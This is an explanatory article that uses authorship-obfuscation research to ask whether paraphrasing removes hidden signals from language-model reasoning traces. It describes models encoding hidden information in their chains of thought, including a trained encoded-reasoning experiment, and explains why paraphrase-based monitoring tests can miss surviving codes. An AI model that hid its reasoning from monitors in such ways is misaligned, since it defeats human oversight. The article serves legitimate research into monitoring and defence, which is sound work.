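# How much hidden signal survives rewriting: evidence from authorship obfuscation

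## Writing style, rewriting and hidden information in AI reasoning

Authorship obfuscation means rewriting a text so that nobody can tell from its style who wrote it. It is a defence against stylometry, the measurement of writing style, which researchers use mainly to identify who wrote anonymous or disputed documents. Its most obvious users are whistleblowers and others who publish anonymously. The survey *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (Wang, 2023) dates the first research on such defences to around 2006.

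A similar problem has since come up in AI safety. Language models often write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers read those steps to check what a model is doing. But a model could hide information in its choice of words, where a human reader wouldn't notice it, and use it later. One proposed safeguard is to have a second model paraphrase the text, which might remove the hidden information along with the original wording. Whether it does has to be tested, and researchers in stylometry have run experiments for about two decades on a closely related question, whether rewriting a text hides who wrote it.

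Both problems involve a signal, which is any property of a text that lets a reader infer something the text does not state. In both, a writer produces a text that carries the signal, a rewriter tries to remove it, and a reader tries to recover it from what is left. In authorship research, the writer is a person, the rewriter is an obfuscator (a person or program that tries to hide who the author is), and the reader is an attributor (a program or model that names the author). In the AI case, the writer is a language model, the rewriter is a paraphraser (usually another language model instructed to keep the meaning and change the wording), and the reader is a decoder (any person or program that recovers a deliberately hidden signal). Roger and Greenblatt (2023) used these three roles in the experiments for *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*. An encoder answers a question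 while hiding a random string of bits in the answer, a paraphraser rewrites the answer, and a decoder tries to recover the string.

Random words would defeat any attributor, as Wang points out, but they would also destroy the message. An experiment therefore has to report both how the rewriting changed the content and how well the reader does after it, compared with before and with chance.

### How stylometry identifies an author

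Most ideas can be phrased in several ways, and people differ in the phrasing they tend to choose. For example, "We were unable to find an appropriate attendant for her" and "We could not find the right care-giver for her" (both from Wang's survey) mean practically the same thing. Wang describes an experiment by Baayen and colleagues in which eight Dutch students with similar educations each wrote nine short pieces on set topics. When the researchers' method had to decide which of two students wrote an unlabelled piece, it picked the right one more than 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

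The classic case is the *Federalist Papers*, essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published anonymously in 1787 and 1788 to win New York's support for the US Constitution. Historians disagreed about whether Hamilton or Madison wrote twelve of them. Mosteller and Wallace (1963), in *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, tried to settle the question by counting words. The two men differed in their use of function words, which are the articles, prepositions, conjunctions and other small words that a text needs whatever it is about. Hamilton wrote "upon" about three times in every thousand words, and Madison about once in six thousand. Sentence length didn't help, since Hamilton averaged 34.55 words and Madison 34.59. Words like "war" didn't help either, because their frequency depends on the topic.

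For each word, Mosteller and Wallace calculated how probable its count in a disputed essay would be if Hamilton had written the essay, and how probable if Madison had. They treated the words as independent, so the logarithms of these ratios add up:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{counts}\mid\text{Hamilton})}{P(\text{counts}\mid\text{Madison})}=\sum_i \log\frac{P(x_i\mid\text{Hamilton})}{P(x_i\mid\text{Madison})}$$

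where $x_i$ is the count of word $i$. For example, take a 2,000-word essay that never uses "upon". Hamilton's rate predicts six occurrences and Madison's a third of one. Under the Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of rare events, the probability of seeing none is $e^{-6}$ for Hamilton and $e^{-1/3}$ for Madison, so this one word gives odds of about 290 to 1 for Madison. (Mosteller and Wallace also used a distribution that lets an author's rate vary between essays, which gives more cautious odds.)

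Their final calculation used 30 words and favoured Madison for all twelve essays. The odds were weakest for No. 55, at 80 to 1 after corrections. To their surprise, a group of eight very common words, including "to", "of" and "by", contributed more than "upon" did. This makes an author harder to hide, because an editor might notice "upon" and change it, but much of the evidence lay in small differences spread across words they would probably overlook.

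Later researchers added other features. Character n-grams are short sequences of characters, such as "th" or "ing", and their frequencies are very informative. Gröndahl and Asokan (2019), in *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings*, give three reasons: even a short text contains many characters, misspellings have little effect on the counts, and n-grams indirectly reflect other habits, since someone who often writes "the" will also produce a lot of "th". Punctuation is also useful and depends little on the topic. Syntax is usually measured by the frequency of part-of-speech pairs, such as an adjective followed by a noun, though grammatical patterns are sparse in short texts. Gröndahl and Asokan also summarise Grieve's comparison of 39 kinds of feature on the same texts. Single words (with punctuation) and short character n-grams did best, while sentence length, word length and vocabulary richness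 did modestly or badly.

Writeprints, the most common ready-made feature set, combines all of these. The version in *Fighting Authorship Linkability with Crowdsourcing* (2014) includes average word length, the frequency of every three-letter sequence from "aaa" to "zzz", part-of-speech pairs and 512 function words. A classifier then uses these features to identify the author. This is usually a support vector machine, which treats each text as a point with one coordinate per feature and looks for the boundary that best separates one author's points from another's. Gröndahl and Asokan report that in the first test of Writeprints, this kind of analysis identified the right author out of 20 candidates 97.69% of the time, from articles of only 84 to 346 words.

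Instead of using a hand-made list, a neural author embedding uses a network to turn text directly into a vector, a row of numbers, so that texts by the same author are close together. Rivera Soto, Miano and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Universal Authorship Representations*, introduced the embedding now known as LUAR, which maps a collection of texts to 512 numbers. During training, they drew 128 authors at a time, took two collections from each, and adjusted the network to make same-author pairs more similar than different-author pairs. They trained one version on comments by a million Reddit users. When they ranked the candidate matches for a new Reddit author's comments, the right one was among the top eight 65.6% of the time, against 10.3% for a simpler method based on weighted word counts.

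The drawback is that it is hard to tell which properties of the text LUAR relies on. Some may relate to topic, and *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023), a study of the same kind of embedding, acknowledges that it may be impossible to separate style from topic completely. LUAR's accuracy also depends heavily on its training texts. A version that Rivera Soto and colleagues trained on fan fiction ranked the correct Reddit author in the top eight only 12.1% of the time.

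LUAR is still in regular use. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) compares six style embeddings and selects the original Reddit-trained LUAR. But LUAR is not always more accurate than older methods. In *The Assistant Erased You* (2026), an attributor that used surface features had an accuracy of 0.938 on Enron emails and 0.910 on Reuters news articles, compared with 0.713 and 0.710 for LUAR. The two were equally accurate on blogs. A rewriter that defeats LUAR may therefore still fail against the older methods.

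### Attribution, verification and lists of candidates

Attribution picks an author from a list of candidates. Verification compares a text with one person's known writing and decides whether the same person wrote both. An embedding gives only a degree of similarity, so verification also needs a threshold. *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024), for instance, set LUAR's threshold at the median distance between pairs of training texts.

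Researchers often report the AUC so that they don't have to choose a single threshold. The AUC is the probability that a random same-author pair gets a higher similarity score than a random different-author pair, so guessing gives 0.5. With LUAR on blog posts, *PersonalBench* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.76 from single posts and 0.96 from five posts together. A signal that looks faint in one paragraph may therefore be clear over several pages.

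The *Federalist* problem had a closed list of candidates, meaning that the list was sure to contain the true author. If some third person had written No. 55, the method would still have attributed it to Hamilton or Madison. An employer looking for the source of a leak among the staff is in roughly the same position. With an open list, the true author may be missing, so the attributor needs a way to answer "none of these" or has to verify each candidate separately. Language-model agents can make an open problem more like a closed one. The agent in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) first searches for possible authors and then compares the text with each of them, so the list is closed if the search has found the true author.

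The meaning of an accuracy figure also depends on the number of candidate authors. Wang cites accuracy of more than 90% with 50 candidates, and more than 20% in a study of 100,000 bloggers. The method used on the bloggers was wrong most of the time, but it was more than 20,000 times as accurate as random guessing.

According to Wang, attribution requires several thousand words of known writing from each candidate and usually several hundred words of disputed text, preferably in the same genre. It also requires text that nobody has heavily edited, a condition that obfuscation deliberately violates. Even without obfuscation, an author's style is less distinctive than a fingerprint. Gröndahl and Asokan point out that people change their style with the situation, and they cite a study in which 1,000 authors fell into only 16 stylistic clusters, with no clear separation between individuals.

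### Hidden information in reasoning traces

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes while working towards an answer. Some problems take more steps than a model can manage without writing anything down. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) explain in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* how this helps overseers. If a model would need its trace to carry out some reasoning, and that reasoning does not appear in the trace, the model is not doing it. This argument fails if the trace can contain reasoning that the overseer does not see.

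Steganography means hiding a message in something that appears to contain none. Encoded reasoning, a term Roger and Greenblatt take from Lanham and colleagues, is steganography in a model's own thinking. The trace contains reasoning steps in a form that the model can use but an outside reader cannot see.

In a small experiment, Roger and Greenblatt gave GPT-3.5-Turbo political questions with a short biography of the user, and trained it to give the answer the user would agree with. The biography revealed the user's politics only indirectly, through a birth year and an opinion of whoever was elected president when the user was a certain age. The model could not reliably infer the user's politics without first working out the election year, so the researchers assigned a different opening sentence to each of 18 election years. The sentence for 1972 was "To finalize my beliefs, I will deliberate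 over the matter at hand." A model trained to begin with the matching sentence agreed with users more often than one trained to answer directly, while a model trained to begin with a random sentence from the same list did not improve. The improvement therefore came from the information in the choice of sentence, although the model failed to learn the encoding in two of the six training runs.

The vocabulary has changed since 2023. Schulz and colleagues use "encoded reasoning" only for reasoning that is illegible but not disguised. They call it "steganographic messaging" when a model hides information it already has, and "steganographic reasoning" when it computes inside text that seems to be about something else. Roger and Greenblatt's "encoded reasoning" covers this last case. Schulz and colleagues write that, as of September 2026, nobody had observed steganographic reasoning in a production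 model.

The model that writes a hidden message can also be the one that decodes it. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (2025) distinguishes messages that one model passes to another from messages that a model leaves for its own later reasoning. The model also does not need to intend to deceive, as the forum post *Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning* stresses. A trace can hold hidden information even if the model has no notion of a reader to hide it from.

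Paraphrasing is a natural countermeasure to this kind of code. If the information lies in the choice among equivalent wordings, a rewriter that chooses the wording again should erase it. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) describes a setup in which a separate model rewrites the reasoning trace before the first model continues from it or answers, so that only the rewritten version can influence what follows. Roger and Greenblatt argue that the paraphraser should be a weaker model that the developers trust. A paraphraser that can read the code might carry it over into the new wording. Rewording an answer is also often easier than producing one, so a weaker model may still paraphrase well.

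Developers have also used paraphrasing to test for hidden information in reasoning traces. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) discusses a method that Anthropic used to evaluate Claude Opus 4.6. The evaluators train one copy of a base model on the original traces and another on paraphrased traces, then compare how well the two solve new problems. If they do equally well, the original wording apparently held nothing important. Anwar and colleagues object that the two copies would also do equally well if a hidden code had survived the paraphrasing, because both would have learned from it. Equal performance is therefore weak evidence that the traces contain no code unless the paraphraser has been shown to remove codes.

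Stylometry can supply evidence about rewriters, but the signal it studies has a different origin from a hidden code. An author's style is usually involuntary. Nerbonne (2007), in *The Exact Analysis of Text*, traces the value of very common words to the unconscious tendencies they reflect, and cites the advice that good features should be "relatively immune from conscious control". People can disguise their style with effort, but Hamilton did not write "upon" to identify himself. A code, by contrast, is in the text because a decoder can use it, whether somebody designed it or training happened to reward it.

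## Measuring how much of a signal is left

The simplest measure of a rewriter is the accuracy drop, which is how many percentage points of accuracy an attributor loses when it is given rewritten texts instead of originals. *The Assistant Erased You* calls this the Idiolect Erasure Rate (an idiolect is one person's way of using a language). In that study, a small language model rewrote blog posts by 50 authors to make them clearer and more professional. The accuracy of an attributor that used short sequences of characters and words fell from 81% to 42.5%, a drop of 38.5 points.

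The drop alone doesn't tell us how much is left, because guessing would still get 2% right. Retention is the share of above-chance accuracy that survives:

$$\text{retention}=\frac{\text{accuracy after}-\text{chance}}{\text{accuracy before}-\text{chance}}$$

Retention is 100% if rewriting doesn't change the attributor's accuracy, and zero if it reduces that accuracy to chance. For the blog posts, retention is (42.5 − 2)/(81 − 2), or 51%.

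A larger drop in accuracy can go with higher retention. On Reuters news articles by 25 journalists, the same attributor's accuracy fell ten points, from 91% to 81%. Chance was 4%, so retention was 89%. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, asked language models to name the author of a single text from memory. Paraphrasing lowered Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy on Reddit comments by only six points, from 16.8% to 10.4%. Chance was practically zero because the model had to produce a username without a list, so retention was about 62%.

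### Chance, candidates and text length

A test in *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (Habib, Adewumi and colleagues, 2026) shows why accuracy should be compared with chance. Language models received a blog post and a list of anonymous author labels, with no samples of anyone's writing. The best model, Gemma, scored 43.3% with 3 candidates and 8.0% with 15, a fall of 35 points even though nobody had rewritten anything. Chance fell too, from 33.3% to 6.7%. With ten posts per author, Gemma got 13 of 30 right in the first case and 12 of 150 in the second, where guessing would average 10 in both. There was probably no signal to lose. Retention is useless in a case like this because its denominator is close to zero, so a few lucky answers can change it completely.

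Even a strong attributor is more accurate when it can choose from a list of candidates. Desai and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 identify who wrote 2,000 anonymous reviews from ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. It named 55.4% of the reviewers correctly without a list and, on the same reviews, 76.1% when it could choose from the 3,672 names on the conference's public list of reviewers. Some reviewers had opted out of that list, so the maximum with it was 84.1%. An experimenter who offered a list before the rewriting but not after it would find a large drop in accuracy even if the rewriter had copied every text unchanged.

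Attacks identify fewer people as the list of candidates grows, and the decline is fairly regular. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) drew nested subsets from a pool of 10,000 candidate profiles, always keeping the true match. At a fixed level of precision, the share of users that the attack identified fell roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Going from 100 candidates to 1,000 therefore lowers the share by about as many percentage points as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The paper extends the line to a million candidates, but with large margins of error. A rewriter that looks adequate when tested against 10,000 candidates may protect people much less against an employer with a list of 20.

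Text length also strongly affects how often a model can identify an author. In *AuthBench* (Huang, Zhang and Cardie, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B searched a large collection for other texts by the same author as a given text. It ranked one in its top five for 13.5% of texts of up to ten tokens (words or parts of words) and 54.3% of texts of more than 500 tokens. Genre may explain part of this difference, since the short and long texts are of different kinds. Desai and colleagues found a similar pattern within one genre. Fable 5.2 identified the author for 13.8% of stories under 500 words and 43.3% of stories over 4,000 words, though each group had only about 30 stories.

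Length matters because paraphrasers often shorten texts. If a rewriter cuts a 400-word message to 250 words, some of the drop in attribution accuracy comes from the attributor having less to read, so a fair comparison would also test it on originals cut to 250 words. The originals should be cut only after the full messages have been rewritten. *The Assistant Erased You* kept messages of up to 400 words whole because AI assistants partly reconstruct incomplete fragments, which would have confounded the result.

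### A lower bound in bits

Retention describes an attributor's performance, so we need a measure of information to describe the text itself. One bit is the information that settles a choice between two equally likely answers, so identifying one of $K$ equally likely authors takes $\log_2 K$ bits, or 3.32 bits for ten authors. The mutual information between author and text, written $I$, is the average amount by which reading the text reduces uncertainty about the author.

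Fano's inequality turns an error rate into a minimum for $I$. If an attributor is wrong a fraction $e$ of the time, then

$$I\;\ge\;\log_2 K-H(e)-e\log_2(K-1)$$

$$H(e)=-e\log_2 e-(1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, explain the formula by asking how much uncertainty about the author remains after the attributor's guess. Learning whether the guess is right provides $H(e)$ bits. If it is wrong, which happens a fraction $e$ of the time, identifying the author among the remaining $K-1$ takes at most $\log_2(K-1)$ bits. Any reduction from the original $\log_2 K$ bits of uncertainty must have come from the text.

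Take an invented example with ten authors, in which accuracy falls from 80% to 45%. Chance is 10%, so retention is 35/70, or 50%. The bound works out as follows:

| Bits per text | Before rewriting | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Initial uncertainty, $\log_2 10$ | 3.32 | 3.32 |
| Is the guess right? $H(e)$ | 0.72 | 0.99 |
| If not, who is it? $e\log_2 9$ | 0.63 | 1.74 |
| Minimum information | 1.97 | 0.59 |

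The minimum falls by 70%, while above-chance accuracy falls by half. The true amounts of information before and after rewriting could be anywhere from their minimums up to 3.32 bits, so we can't conclude that only 30% of the information is left. The second column does show that at least 0.59 bits per text remain after rewriting.

Textbooks often give a shorter version of the inequality, $I\ge(1-e)\log_2 K-1$. It is nearly as good for long lists of candidates, but Scarlett and Cevher point out that it is meaningless for two candidates. The right-hand side can never be positive in that case, so short lists need the full version.

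When accuracy is low, the true leakage can be far above the minimum. Li, Guo and Hopper (2017) give an example in *Measuring Information Leakage in Website Fingerprinting Attacks and Defenses*, a study of the anonymity network Tor. Tor hides what its users read but not the volume and timing of their traffic, which often let an eavesdropper work out which website someone is visiting. Defences disguise the traffic, and researchers usually judge them by how far they reduce a classifier's accuracy. Li and colleagues calculated that with 100 candidate websites, an accuracy of 5% is compatible with anything from 0.06 to 6.36 bits of leakage. The low figure is Fano's minimum, which applies when the classifier's errors are spread evenly. The high figure applies when the classifier nearly always mistakes a given site for the same wrong one, so that anyone who knew which sites it confused could correct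 its answers.

In the ten-author example, guesses that are 45% accurate could carry up to 2.33 bits, assuming the attributor is equally reliable whichever author it names. That is more than the minimum of 1.97 bits before the rewriting, so the two accuracy figures don't prove that the guesses became less informative.

Accuracy counts only the first guess. An attributor might narrow 1,000 authors to a list of five that includes the right one half the time. Its first guess could still be wrong nine times out of ten, but it would have extracted at least 2.8 bits of information about the author, by a version of Fano's inequality that Scarlett and Cevher give for approximate answers. Accuracy also doesn't measure how well an attributor's confidence predicts whether it is right. In Desai and colleagues' tests, Fable 5.2 named the correct author for 27% of the public texts, but it was right 87%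 of the time when it reported a confidence of at least 25%, which it did for a quarter of its answers. Someone who wanted to unmask people could discard the other answers.

### What rewriting can do to information

Write $A$ for the author, $T$ for the original text, $T'$ for the rewritten text and $\hat A$ for the attributor's guess. Each depends on the author only through the one before it, and the data-processing inequality then gives

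$$I(A;\hat A)\;\le\;I(A;T')\;\le\;I(A;T)$$

The right-hand part means that rewriting cannot add information about the author. A rewriter that sees only the text can keep what the text reveals or lose some of it, and a second rewriting cannot bring back what the first one lost. (For deliberate messages, the most information that can get through a given rewriter is its channel capacity.)

The condition that the rewriter sees only the text is easy to violate. An assistant that has samples of the user's earlier writing, or just the user's name, can add habits that were absent from the draft. Desai and colleagues asked Opus 5.5 to write two Reddit comments in the style of each of 565 accounts, giving it only the username and the forum. They then asked Opus 5.5 who had written these imitations. It named the imitated account at least once for 74 of the 166 accounts that it rated as familiar and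 could identify from real comments.

The left-hand part of the inequality is the reason Fano's bound works at all: the guess cannot contain more about the author than the rewritten text does. It also means that different attributors give different minimums for the same quantity, and the highest one counts. On the 50 blog authors, LUAR started level with the surface attributor, at 81.5%, but fell to 15% after the rewriting. Treating the authors as equally likely, LUAR's result guarantees only 0.26 bits per post, while the surface attributor's 42.5% guarantees 1.4 bits. Somebody who had tested only LUAR would have reported a retention of 16% and might have thought the rewriter nearly sufficient. (The bound also inherits the sampling error of the accuracy. With 200 posts, 42.5% is uncertain by about seven points either way, and at the low end the guarantee is 1.1 bits.)

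### Usable information

Mutual information measures what a reader with unlimited computing power could learn, so it can be a poor guide to what anyone will find in practice. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an encrypted message. An eavesdropper with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, so it contains as much information about the sender's plans as the plain message, even though any realistic reader would learn almost nothing from it.

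Their alternative, usable information or V-information, fixes a class of readers $\mathcal V$ and asks how much the best of them gains from the text. A reader here is any rule that takes a text and returns a probability for each author. Its loss is the average of $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to the true author, so it pays nothing for being certain and right, and a lot for being nearly certain and wrong. Then

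$$H_{\mathcal V}(A\mid T)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\;\mathbb E\big[-\log_2 f[T](A)\big]$$

$$I_{\mathcal V}(T\to A)=H_{\mathcal V}(A)-H_{\mathcal V}(A\mid T)$$

where $H_{\mathcal V}(A)$ is the smallest loss that the same readers can achieve without seeing the text. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible rule, this is ordinary mutual information. A larger class never predicts worse than a smaller one inside it, since it still contains all the smaller class's rules.

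Processing can increase usable information. Decrypting a message, for instance, makes it far more useful to someone who can only read English. Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data-processing inequality, while *Data Checklist* (2024) says the inequality still holds because processing makes existing information easier to use without creating any. Both are correct, since the first statement is about usable information and the second is about total information. A paraphraser could therefore, in principle, expose an author to a simple attributor that had missed the signal in the original text, for example by turning a rare and subtle habit into an obvious one.

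*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* extends the definition so that the gain can be in any unit, including accuracy. If all authors are equally likely, the best accuracy without the text is chance. Accuracy minus chance is therefore the usable information for a class of readers, provided that the attributor is the best reader in the class. Retention is then the share of usable information that survives rewriting. A fixed attributor, tuned to original texts, usually isn't the best reader in its class. It may be close to the best on original texts but far from it on rewritten ones, in which case its retention is too low. An adapted attributor, trained on rewritten texts, gives a retention closer to the definition.

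Better readers also recover more of the signal. On the same Reddit comments, Opus 5.5 named 17% of authors and Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released less than two months later, named 31%. For accounts that Fable 5.2 rated as a little familiar, its accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning effort to 38% at the highest, although there were only 19 such accounts. The steganography paper also found that more reasoning helped. In its test, one model wrote "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, and a second model that had not been given the code worked it out more often when it was made to reason for longer.

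The amount of usable information also depends on what the reader wants to know. The steganography paper disguised reasoning traces with Rot13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet and leaves digits unchanged. A reader who wanted the answer to a maths problem lost almost no information, because the numbers were still there. A reader looking for remarks that showed the model knew it was being tested did much worse as more words were enciphered. A rewriter that passes a test for removing one signal may therefore leave another intact.

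A failed attribution therefore shows only that this attributor did not find the signal, but accuracy well above chance on enough texts proves that the signal is there. Direct estimates of mutual information can be badly wrong. Li and colleagues tried a popular estimator on the traffic of 100 websites and got about 2 bits, although existing attacks recognised the sites with more than 90% accuracy, which by Fano's inequality requires at least 5.5 bits. With a different method, Li's team found that a defence called WTF-PAD leaked an unusual amount of information, and other researchers later broke it with 90% accuracy.

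### Pooling several texts

An author who uses a rewriter to hide usually sends more than one message. The logarithms that Mosteller and Wallace added up over words can also be added up over $n$ texts to compare two authors, $A$ and $B$. The total is the log-likelihood ratio if the texts are independent given the author. When $A$ is the author, the average contribution of one text is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two authors' texts, which is positive unless the rewriter has made them statistically identical. The total therefore grows in proportion to $n$, while its random variation grows only with the square root of $n$, so enough texts will reveal any consistent difference between the two authors.

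For example, suppose that after rewriting the only difference left is that 60% of $A$'s messages contain a semicolon and 40% of $B$'s do. A guess based on one message is right 60% of the time. A guess based on the majority of 25 messages is right about 85% of the time, and with 101 messages this rises to about 98%. If 60 messages out of 100 contain a semicolon, the odds are $1.5^{20}$, or about 3,300 to 1, in favour of $A$.

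Scarlett and Cevher show that, under the same independence condition, $n$ texts together hold at most the sum of the information in each. In the ten-author example, 95% accuracy requires at least 2.88 bits. If each rewritten text held exactly the minimum of 0.59 bits, an attributor would need at least five texts to reach that accuracy. If the texts held more, fewer might be enough.

But texts by one person are rarely independent. Ten posts about the same holiday may all point to the wrong author for the same reason. If the evidence from any two texts has a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ texts provide only as much evidence as $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, a hundred texts are equivalent to about nine independent ones, and adding more texts never raises that above ten.

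Desai and colleagues found that errors can repeat far more often than they would if each answer were independent. They ran Fable 5.2 five times on the same Reddit comments, and it was right about 30% of the time in each run. If every answer had been an independent 30% chance, it would have been wrong all five times on 17% of comments and right all five times on 0.2%. Instead, it was wrong all five times on 63.2% and right all five times on 25%. Asking again added little because the model tended to identify an author either consistently or hardly ever, so the 30% average describes hardly any individual author. It was right in all five runs for 92.7% of comments by the users most familiar to it, and for 0.4% of comments by users completely unfamiliar to it.

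Pooling can even increase a fixed attributor's confidence in the wrong answer. Suppose the rewriter in the semicolon example deletes half of the semicolons, so that they appear in 30% of $A$'s messages and 20% of $B$'s. Given a hundred messages by either author, an attributor fitted to the original rates of 60% and 40% will almost always choose $B$, so its accuracy is 50% and more messages won't help. An attributor fitted to the new rates would be right about 88% of the time on the same messages. When accuracy on pooled rewritten messages levels off, as it did near 50% in *The Assistant Erased You*, the information may be gone, or the attributor may be fitted to the original texts instead of the rewritten ones.

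## Choosing a rewriter: methods and their results against fixed attributors

Researchers usually test a rewriter against a fixed attributor, which is trained only on original texts. A rewriter that fails this test isn't worth considering, since the attributor wasn't even trained to handle rewritten text. Passing is much weaker evidence that a rewriter hides authorship well, especially if it could query the attributor while rewriting.

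Automatic methods range from replacing single words to writing the whole text again. The oldest alternative is for people to write differently on purpose.

### Disguise by hand

In an experiment by Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt (2012), 45 Mechanical Turk workers each supplied at least 6,500 words of their own formal writing and then wrote two essays of about 500 words. In one, they described their neighbourhood and tried to hide their style, with no advice on how to do it. For the other, they read 2,500 words of Cormac McCarthy's *The Road* and then described a day in their life while imitating his style.

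The most accurate attributor was a support vector machine with 557 Writeprints features. It was trained on the existing writing, which included no disguised text, and its accuracy on both kinds of essay fell to near or below chance. Wang, Juola and Riddell (2026), in *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment*, reran the analysis on the same data and also found a large drop. Their version picked the right author from 40 candidates 82.1% of the time on the existing writing.

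But the existing writing was a poor baseline. People tend to submit several pieces on similar subjects, which helps an attributor match them. The essays were on new subjects, so accuracy would probably have fallen even if nobody had disguised their writing.

Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with new participants and a control group. Everyone wrote about their neighbourhood, and participants were randomly assigned to hide their style, imitate McCarthy or get no instructions about style. The attributor was again trained only on undisguised writing. With ten candidates, it identified the right author for 36.6% of the control essays, 21.5% of the imitations and 14.0% of the essays in which participants tried to hide their style. Retention was therefore 43% for imitation and 15% for hiding.

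The control group makes the effect look much smaller. Hiding one's style cost the attributor 22.6 points compared with the control essays. Compared with the 82.1% from the existing writing in the older data, the same result would look like a drop of 68 points. (That figure comes from different people and a longer list of candidates, so this only gives a rough idea of the scale.)

Retention also varied with the number of candidates. For hiding, it was 33% with five candidates, and with 20 the accuracy was 4.3%, slightly below chance. The samples were small, with 21 people in the control group, 27 who hid their style and 17 who imitated McCarthy. The paper's very low p-values overstate the evidence because they are calculated from 1,000 overlapping sets of candidates drawn from the same few people. In the original study, imitation had worked better than hiding. Wang and colleagues suggest McCarthy's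 style may be easier to imitate in a story about one's day than in a description of a neighbourhood.

### Synonyms and rules

The simplest automatic method replaces words without restructuring the sentences. It was the least effective of the three entries in the 2016 author-masking contest at PAN, an annual series of text-analysis contests. The attributors were 44 verification programs from earlier PAN contests, developed before the obfuscators and therefore without any of the rewritten texts.

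In *The Case for Being Average*, Karadzhov, Mihaylova and colleagues (2017) report the average drop in the verifiers' scores on four test sets. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the scores by 0.03 to 0.05, and round-trip translation (into other languages and back) by 0.06 to 0.12. Their own program lowered them the most, by 0.10 to 0.16. They give only the drops, so we can't calculate retention.

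Their program pushes a text towards the average. It measures properties such as sentence length, punctuation and the share of function words, and compares them with averages from a collection of other texts. It joins sentences with "and", "as" or "yet" if they are too short, and splits them at "and" if they are too long. It adds or deletes commas, corrects spelling or inserts common mistakes, and replaces the most or least frequent words. Finally, it adds random changes, such as switching between British and American spelling. The order of the ideas and much of the wording stay the same.

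The contest version could not control how much it changed a text. For instance, it lowered the share of function words from 0.52 to 0.45, overshooting the target of 0.50. A revised version hit the target, but Karadzhov and colleagues had not yet tested how well it hid authors.

An entry from 2017 simplified sentences instead. It expanded contractions, deleted most remarks in brackets, removed linking phrases and explanations of names, and replaced some words with synonyms. *A Girl Has No Name* (Mahmood, Ahmad and colleagues, 2019) compared it with the translation and averaging entries, because these were the top three in PAN's 2018 overview. One attributor in the study was a random forest (a large set of decision trees whose predictions count as votes) with Writeprints features, trained on original texts. Its accuracy among ten bloggers was 87.0% before rewriting, 63.3% after averaging, 57.9%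 after translation and 52.0% after simplification. Retention was therefore 69%, 62% and 55%, respectively.

The averaging program had beaten translation in the contest but did worse than translation here. All three methods did badly on ten authors of scholarly texts against a neural network that was also trained only on originals. The network's accuracy was 59.2% on the originals. Translation lowered it by 6.2 points, simplification by 2.0 and averaging not at all.

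### Searching for changes that fool an attributor

These rules change a text without checking whether the changes have worked. Mutant-X, the program that Mahmood and colleagues developed, has access to an attributor and uses its answers to guide the rewriting:

1. Start with a pool that contains only the original document.
2. From each document in the pool, make five new versions, and replace 5% of the words in each. The program picks the words at random but skips names. Each replacement comes from a word embedding, which places words with similar meanings close together. Mahmood and colleagues adjusted theirs so that "good" would not turn into "bad".
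3. Take some pairs of documents, cut both at a random point and swap their second halves.
4. Score every version and keep the best five.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the attributor names somebody else, or for at most 25 rounds.

The program runs this whole search 100 times and returns the successful version that is most similar to the original. The score in step 4 is

$$F=\frac{1}{\alpha C+(1-\alpha)(1-M)}$$

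where $C$ is the attributor's confidence in the true author and $M$ is METEOR, a measure of similarity between 0 and 1 that counts matching words, word stems and synonyms. Mahmood and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.75, so evasion has three times the weight of similarity. A version with $C=0.8$ and $M=0.9$ scores 1.6, while one with $C=0.3$ and $M=0.6$ scores 3.1. The search would therefore accept a clear loss of similarity to make the attributor less confident.

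Mutant-X always replaces one word with another, so it leaves sentence boundaries, punctuation and the number of words unchanged. It can replace prepositions and conjunctions, however, so it does affect function words. The results depended heavily on the attributor and the texts:

| Attributor | Authors | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 5 scholarly | 87.0% | 23.0% | 4% |
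| Random forest | 10 scholarly | 69.4% | 10.2% | 0% |
| Random forest | 5 bloggers | 93.0% | 69.0% | 67% |
| Random forest | 10 bloggers | 87.0% | 47.5% | 49% |
| Neural network | 5 scholarly | 73.0% | 53.0% | 62% |
| Neural network | 10 scholarly | 59.2% | 24.5% | 29% |
| Neural network | 5 bloggers | 97.0% | 85.0% | 84% |
| Neural network | 10 bloggers | 85.5% | 41.0% | 41% |

The paper's headline figure, a drop of 64 points, is from the top row, where the test set probably had only about 30 documents, judging by the percentages. Although neither attributor was trained on rewritten texts, Mutant-X had access to the one it was tested against. Its search stops at the first version that the attributor gets wrong, so low accuracy shows only that the search succeeded. Mahmood and colleagues found that Mutant-X did much worse when the adversary used a different attributor from the one that guided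 the search.

One way to avoid this is to target a statistical property of the text. *Heuristic Authorship Obfuscation* (2019) searches for the smallest changes that make a text differ enough from the author's other writing, measured by the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two frequency distributions. The paper reports that these changes defeat several leading verifiers, including some based on data compression.

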